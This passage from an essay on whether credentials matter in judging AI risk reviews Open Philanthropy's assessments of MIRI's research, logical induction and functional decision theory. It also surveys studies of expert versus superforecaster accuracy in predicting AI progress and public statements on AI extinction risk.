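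"Asymptotic Convergence" received the worst reviews. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, because the paper's proofs had several gaps. This reviewer also found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about reasoning with too little of it.

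Reviewers can be wrong too. The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the paper hadn't used a standard method that weights each forecaster by its past success. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example designed to make that method fail. But he accepted the criticism about the gaps, conceding that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

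Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and possibly Kosoy's draft, which got very mixed reviews. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

This comparison is harsh, because it covers only five selected results. But MIRI had put them forward as particularly noteworthy, and it had several researchers and spent $1.65 million in 2015. The reviews are good evidence that these researchers could do real mathematics, and fairly good evidence that most of what they produced was not exceptional. They also reflect better on Fallenstein and Kumar than on Soares, who co-wrote both poorly reviewed papers.

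### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews came in, Soares emailed Open Philanthropy his expectations for the outside reviewers. He later published them:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent but not very interesting |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Easy, with gaps in the proofs |
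| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Some of the predictions he wrote alongside these numbers were strikingly accurate. He expected most reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to say that it was well written and correct, but that they couldn't tell whether the mathematics was hard or what it was for. He also correctly predicted complaints that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored obvious simplifications. But he said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that paper's result incorrect, and he didn't foresee the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar.

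The numbers themselves did no better than guessing. Open Philanthropy published five outside reviews of the three finished papers. Suppose we count them as one "good", two "meh" for "Inductive Coherence" and two "bad" for "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares's forecasts then gave this set of results a probability of

0.10 × 0.60² × 0.35² = 0.0044

Someone who gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance for every review would have given the actual results a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 0.0041. The likelihood ratio between Soares's forecast and this one is about 1.07. Counting one of the harsh reviews as "meh" raises it to about 1.7. That is too little evidence to tell whether Soares forecasts well, and he did warn that he hadn't thought hard about the probabilities.

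Open Philanthropy reported MIRI's prediction that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. This might excuse the poor reviews, because if good and bad work are equally likely to get a cool reception, the reviews are uninformative. Just predicting poor reviews correctly wouldn't excuse them, any more than a student who correctly predicts failing an exam has shown that the exam was unfair.

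If this excuse means that good and bad work are equally likely to disappoint the reviewers, then they are also equally likely to please them, and praise from the same kind of reviewer would be worthless as evidence too. MIRI could consistently say that bad reviews are only weak evidence. Suppose that 80 percent of good work and 90 percent of poor work would get a cool reception. Good work would then be 0.89 times as likely as poor work to get a cool reception, and twice as likely to get a warm one. But the reviewers did recognize difficult and unusual work when they read Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, even though Soares recalled that it left out the connection to AI entirely. That makes it harder to believe that the other papers failed to impress them only because MIRI's work is strange.

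Yudkowsky offered a subtler defense, in comments that Soares published with his own. He argued that early progress in AI safety mostly consists of stating problems clearly, such as how to give an AI an off switch that it has no reason to interfere with. He expected the techniques that eventually work to have "very simple cores", which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He may be right, since many important ideas look obvious afterward. But unimportant ideas can be simple too, so a reviewer who finds a result easy still needs another reason to think it matters.

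Soares didn't rely much on any of these excuses. He agreed with almost all of the "day or two" review. MIRI called the criticisms generally reasonable but said the two disappointing papers had led to something better.

### Good mathematics about the wrong problem?

The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious than the complaints about quality. They strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One adviser thought Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb learned from experience rather than mainly on proving theorems, so the problem the paper solved would probably never come up.

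Soares didn't expect AI to work by proving theorems either. He used logic because it is the best-developed tool for studying how a limited reasoner should think about its own reasoning. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was much more pessimistic about this than they were, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

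On that last point, later events support the advisers. Today's leading systems all came from deep learning, and MIRI's theories did not change the field's direction. It is still unclear whether such systems can be made safe without the understanding Soares wanted, and this is one of the main disagreements between him and critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he is right that this understanding is necessary, the research may have failed because the problem was as hard as he said.

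Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It had encouraged other people to enter the field, and its unusual pessimism might help it notice problems that others missed. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

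The reviewers didn't have to estimate the chance that AI would kill everyone. Amodei and Christiano both take that danger seriously, so their doubts about MIRI's research don't imply doubts about the danger. Better reviews wouldn't have supported Yudkowsky's near certainty either, because it is a forecast, which can't be proved like a theorem.

### Logical induction

Shortly after the grant, MIRI released its fifth result, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from a gap in probability theory. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing the calculation. Real people and computers can't do this, and the usual theory doesn't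 cover what they should believe until they have done the calculation.

The solution treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

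This requirement has many consequences. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing the statement "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too distant to calculate. About a tenth of them will be 7s. A trader who sells 1,000 shares on different digits collects 300 dollars, eventually pays out about 100, and can repeat this forever. To avoid being exploited, the reasoner has to lower the price toward 10 cents, so it learns the right probability without calculating the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting the requirement exists. They also acknowledged that it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach sensible answers, calling it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

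According to Soares, logical induction grew out of the two papers that reviewers had disliked. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respected logical connections and the one in "Asymptotic Convergence" learned from patterns, but the simplest ways of doing each were incompatible. Trying to combine them produced the better theory. One reviewer had predicted that "Asymptotic Convergence" wouldn't lead to significant future work. By MIRI's account it already had, but the result was confidential, so the reviewer couldn't have known about it.

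Soares's paper from the 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), is an abridged version, without proofs, of a paper that runs to more than 120 pages. MIRI said it was submitting the full version to journals, but it appears to have remained a preprint. Outside MIRI's own publications, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), another preprint, calls the full version the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, though that preprint builds on the work and the field is small.

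### One favorable review and 3.75 million dollars

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding. Before that, it had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

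The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old one. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, MIRI had to raise a matching amount from other supporters. Open Philanthropy also had a reason for giving more that was unrelated to the review. It had made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

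Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of the research, but it now found it more credible that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the size of the grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was no longer skeptical or thought the benefit likely.

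Finding one enthusiastic reviewer is also easier than it sounds. If one in ten outstanding researchers would love a result, the chance that at least one of ten would love it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked. Still, a strong researcher praised the result that MIRI considered its best, and the 2016 reviewers had never seen the finished paper. MIRI's best work was probably considerably better than the average of what those reviewers read.

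Gregory Lewis, whose essay on epistemic modesty recommended deferring to experts, had expected otherwise. After reading the 2016 assessment, he bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate the research more favorably. When MIRI's staff answered his criticisms, Lewis replied that unimpressive research explained the experts' reaction much better than misunderstanding did. He thought a group that couldn't explain its value to a sympathetic reader after 100 hours was starting to resemble a mystical tradition.

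Lewis lost, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI. Both men deserve credit for turning a vague disagreement into a bet they could settle. But the bet was about what a funder would write, not whether the research was good, and one even-odds bet is very little evidence of either man's judgment. Lewis's original reading of the evidence was sensible, but the experts he deferred to later got new evidence.

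Dewey also remained doubtful. In 2017 he estimated about a 10 percent chance that agent foundations, if it matured, would significantly help people build safe AI. He still favored funding some of it because few others would and because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful people who believed in it far more strongly than he did.

### The decision theory

Dewey was much more positive about MIRI's decision theory. He was pretty sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously had told him so, though he acknowledged that it had few advocates in the profession. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* likewise describes a long-running split in which many rationalists take the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists do not.

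Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, illustrates functional decision theory with blackmail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackmailer can predict with 99 percent accuracy who will pay, and threatens only people he expects to pay. Paying costs 1,000 dollars and exposure costs 50,000. People who always pay get blackmailed 99 percent of the time and lose 990 dollars on average, while people who never pay get blackmailed 1 percent of the time and lose 500. Under the theory, you should be someone who refuses to pay, even after you have received a threat.

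Schwarz thinks this is insane advice for that person, who has already been blackmailed and can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $50,000. He agrees that refusers can do better on average over a lifetime, but doesn't think that makes refusing rational once the threat has been made. He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls several of his criticisms unfair or plainly wrong.

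Schwarz's objections to publishing the paper were more concrete. The theory asks agents to imagine that a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, which is like imagining that 2 + 2 were 5. Schwarz complained that the paper gave no method for working out what would follow. It claimed that the theory outperformed its rivals but offered no neutral measure of performance, and it didn't mention two similar earlier proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He also found its criticisms of rival theories largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

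Supervision or a good co-author could have fixed most of these problems, and Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. He noted that leading philosophy journals accept under 5 percent of submissions, and wrote that this rejection was "not because Yudkowsky and Soares are outsiders". That statement deserves some weight because he volunteered it while praising many of Yudkowsky's blog posts, but as the referee he may not be the best judge of his own fairness.

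Soares then had more success with a paper he wrote with Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted their "Cheating Death in Damascus", and noted that a vote had once ranked the journal second in the field for quality. In the title's story, Death has predicted whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and will come for you there tomorrow. Under standard causal decision theory, as soon as you decide on one city you have reason to prefer the other. Levinstein and Soares argued that functional decision theory handles such cases better.

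The acceptance shows that referees at an excellent journal found the theory worth discussing, and that Soares can contribute to work of that standard. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky, who helped develop the ideas but didn't write the accepted paper.

### What became of the research program

MIRI later scaled back its technical ambitions. In 2017 it began new research that it mostly kept secret, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. The agent foundations team has since left.

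MIRI's failure barely helps a novice judge how hard it is to make AI safe, though supporters sometimes treat it as a sign of difficulty because dedicated people worked on the problem for years. MIRI was almost certain to fail if making AI safe is nearly impossible, but it was also likely to fail if the advisers were right in 2016 and it was working on problems that mattered little for deep learning. Suppose the chance of failure was 99 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Failure would then be only 1.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

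## Do credentialed experts predict AI better?

The reviewers of MIRI's papers were judging mathematics, and a good mathematician can still be a bad forecaster. To test whether credentials help with forecasting, researchers have to collect predictions from people with different qualifications and wait to see which come true. Psychologists have been doing this for politics since the 1980s and for AI more recently.

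### Tetlock's 284 experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on nearly 20 years of asking 284 experts for predictions about politics and economics. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes them as highly educated, with an average of more than 12 years in their specialties. Tetlock typically offered them three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Each expert divided ten points among the three to show how likely each outcome was, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock collected 82,361 probabilities. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote, gives the total as about 29,000 predictions, presumably because most predictions contained three probabilities.

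He scored calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If governments survive 60 of 100 elections, a forecaster who says 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which governments will fall. Tetlock therefore also scored discrimination, or how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Both are components of the Brier score:

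Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − discrimination

The forecaster who always says 60 percent scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24. Suppose another says 90 percent for 50 of the elections, where 45 governments survive, and 30 percent for the other 50, where 15 survive. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.24 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.15.

About 15 percent of the events that the political experts Philip Tetlock studied called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not. His major finding, he told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

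Tetlock found that doctorates, years of experience, access to classified information and work on the subject in question made almost no difference to accuracy. He saw no reason to think that people who publish in leading journals read events better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. Fame was a slightly bad sign, since the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than the rest. Style of thinking mattered more. People who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Yudkowsky's critics will see him as a hedgehog, but someone who answers every warning by saying that past panics came to nothing is also applying one big idea.

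Tetlock's book doesn't show that expertise is worthless, though people often cite it as proof. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, says that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. Nearly all the experts had postgraduate training, so Tetlock was comparing very educated people with slightly more educated people. His results can't show how a professor compares with someone who left school after eighth grade.

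Studies of political forecasting may also be a poor guide to forecasting technology. A single speech or assassination can change an election, while computing power and AI test scores have followed fairly steady trends for years. AI researchers see results before the public does, and they partly decide what gets built. Tetlock's later paper offers slight evidence that the value of expertise depends on the subject. It used questions about the distant future that he had asked in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could score until 2022. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move.

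In the 2010s, Tetlock's team ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence agencies and picked out the most accurate of thousands of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* examined the popular claim that these amateurs beat professional analysts by 30 percent and found the evidence much more mixed. One reason is that the superforecasters' forecasts were combined using a better method than the analysts' forecasts were.

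### A mislabeled column

In 2012, Tetlock's skepticism seemed to extend to AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and from old predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each person had arrived at a prediction. They counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts and the other 33 as everybody else. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and at least three others appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and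 not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by occupation:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". But even without the error, the table doesn't show who was right, because the study compared the predictions of experts and non-experts with each other, and most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived.

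These were also predictions that people had chosen to publish, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to announce it. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports a 1973 poll in which Donald Michie asked 63 specialists when AI would match an adult human. Seventeen expected it within 20 years and were wrong, but 26 thought it would take more than 50. A reader who knew only the famous optimistic predictions of that period would have misjudged what the field believed.

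### The 2016 survey, scored

Surveys reduce this problem, although people can still decline to answer. In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and 352 replied. Some questions were about specific milestones with near dates. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected 9 of these milestones by early 2023 and that 10 had happened.

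Their median forecasts got a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. (Another version of Levermore's analysis gives 0.21.) When Levermore stretched the forecast timelines by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26, and when he shrank them by the same factor, it worsened to 0.27. This suggests the researchers had the general speed about right, though Levermore had to decide for himself whether some of the milestones had happened.

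This is a respectable result, but everyone in the survey had peer-reviewed papers. Nobody asked engineers without publications or readers of Yudkowsky's blog the same questions, so we can't tell from the score whether having published papers was linked to better predictions.

Similar researchers have since done much worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences answered a new survey. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In November 2026, people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

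Their longer forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years, but expected every occupation to be fully automatable in 122 years. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every job, so the two answers should have been close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Researchers may have been learning from new evidence, but 2047 was also 24 years away at the time, within the 15 to 25 years that people have long tended to predict.

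### The 2022 tournament

None of these studies compared experts with skilled forecasters on the same questions about AI. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

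According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A novice who trusts credentials would therefore be about eight times as worried as one who trusts forecasting records. People who ask about Yudkowsky's degree usually expect that trusting credentials would make them less worried. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's own estimate.

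The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about AI. Some groups were also tiny. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only nine AI experts answered the question of when advanced AI would arrive. Their median forecast was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060.

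The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it can't show whether a whole group is wrong.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

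| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the experts were clearly closer. I think a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 in their favor is reasonable. Multiplying the ratios for the four results gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, and all four were affected by language models improving faster than expected. Yudkowsky, who has no credentials in the field, had given the Olympiad result at least a 16 percent chance before the tournament started, which was a better forecast than either group's.

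The experts' advantage disappears when the other subjects are included. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the announcement of the full results, reports "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields across all the resolved questions. The small difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants, whatever their background, failed to beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

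Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting the experts' success on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. With only four questions, we can't tell whether the AI experts understood their subject better or were just enthusiastic about it at a time when it was advancing quickly.

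### Accuracy and fear

The tournament's organizers sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and compared the quarters' estimates of long-term risk. They hoped this would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones.

A weak relationship could still exist, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before it can be distinguished from chance. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so the result provides little evidence on whether people who foresaw AI's progress are more worried.

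Suppose a novice ignores this problem and assumes that skill on the benchmark questions does carry over to extinction. If the novice starts out trusting the two groups equally, the average estimate is 1.7 percent. If the benchmarks justify trusting the experts four times as much, it becomes

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.38% = 2.5%

Trusting the experts completely would raise the estimated probability of doom to only 3 percent. Their better record on benchmarks is therefore a reason to be more worried than the superforecasters were, but it doesn't support the view that doom is nearly certain.

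### A panel that keeps answering

The institute now asks a larger group about AI every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 41 of the panel's 76 computer scientists and 54 of its 68 economists are professors. The panel also includes 76 people from the AI industry and 119 who work on AI policy.

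These four kinds of expert make very similar forecasts. The institute compared them in pairs on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists know far more about neural networks than economists do, but this has hardly affected their forecasts. Individual experts disagree much more than the groups do. A quarter of them gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. The median was 60 percent for 2040 and, as Aigazine reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, only 20 percent for 2030.

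The institute's early publicity for the panel misreported one result. It said that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. A predicted share isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote isn't a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report after commenters on the effective altruism forum found the mistake, which required reading the question but no credentials.

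So far the panel has mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an organization that tests AI models, then put the figure at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, a doubling that the forecasters had expected to take eight months.

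Todd, who is on the panel, has informally scored some of its other questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. On the questions he checked, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. This is one participant's review of selected questions, so it is weaker evidence than the institute's scoring of the 2022 tournament.

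The superforecasters have revised their forecasts more than the experts since then. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their rating of AI's likely impact on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.39, compared with 0.20 for experts. Assuming AI that can outperform professionals at nearly all non-physical work comes this century, they now expect it in 2047, three years before the experts do. In 2022, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. The comparison is rough because the definitions and participants have changed, but a novice can no longer assume that superforecasters make more cautious forecasts than experts.

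### Junior forecasters and bots

Some of the best forecasts of AI benchmarks came from people with modest credentials. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of the 421 thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something like human extinction.

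| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

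FrontierMath allows a rough comparison with the credentialed panel. In August 2025 Todd told LEAP that AI would reach 32 percent on this test by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Most panelists therefore expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than the typical AI Digest forecaster had expected by the end of 2025, and the AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right.

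The two surveys may have defined the score differently, though. The 421 had also volunteered through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. Such a group will seem accurate whenever progress is fast. But within the group, people who expected this early did no better than people who expected it later.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a longer record on AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions out of 111. The site's forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They did much worse on AI than on the site's other questions, so general forecasting practice did not make up for a lack of understanding of the subject.

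The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest on general news questions, open to people and machines. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that by August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, an AI system won the contest for the first time and another finished second, AFP reported the following month.

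These systems have no degrees, positions or publications, so the result proves that a forecaster doesn't need them. Forecasters may still need expertise, since the bots learned from a huge amount of text, much of it by experts. Winning one contest also takes luck, especially for the best of many bots. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, and a team of all 274 bots by about 12 points.

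### Subject knowledge, skill and degrees

People with subject knowledge have the best record of predicting AI itself, although the strongest evidence for this is four related questions from one tournament. Skilled general forecasters came second on those questions and tied with them on everything else. The effect of formal credentials alone is unmeasured, because no study has compared people with and without doctorates who know the same amount about AI. The AI Digest survey suggests that following the field closely may be enough for short-term predictions.

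This conflicts with Tetlock's finding that specialists were no better inside their specialty. That may be because specialist knowledge is little help in predicting politics, which would fit specialists' better predictions about nuclear weapons. But if technical knowledge of AI is what helps, the computer scientists in LEAP should forecast differently from the economists, and they barely do. Perhaps the economists who join such a panel already know a lot about AI, or perhaps the experts' success in 2022 came more from optimism than from knowledge. Scoring each profession separately over several years would help settle this.

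Many of the tournament's remaining questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent. Nobody could score a "yes" on the extinction questions, because nobody would be alive to do it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a smaller disaster that the panel also considered in mid-2026, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. People would survive to score that question. However, if one forecaster gives the disaster a 3 percent chance each year and another gives it 1 percent, it would take more than 30 years without such a disaster to halve the odds that the more worried forecaster is right.

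## Do warnings from scientists and laboratory staff settle the question?

Warnings from scientists make Yudkowsky's schooling irrelevant only for claims the scientists have made themselves. His defenders argue that it no longer matters whether he went to high school, because Hinton and other eminent scientists also warn that AI could wipe out humanity. But most of these scientists have signed or said something much milder than "everyone dies".

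### Three public statements

On May 30, 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The organizers deliberately kept the statement short. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found the most severe risks hard to bring up, and that the organizers wanted everyone to know how many experts took those risks seriously. But someone could honestly sign such a statement whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 99 percent.

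The second statement, from October 22, 2025, goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized it, later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry, whose support shows how widespread the concern is but not whether it is justified.

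This is the closest of the three to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but the signers gave no probability of extinction. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence and that experts want to ban it. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. Tegmark seems to have got his 95 percent by counting everyone outside that 5 percent. Some experts do want a ban, but a list of signatures can't show how many experts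 don't want one.

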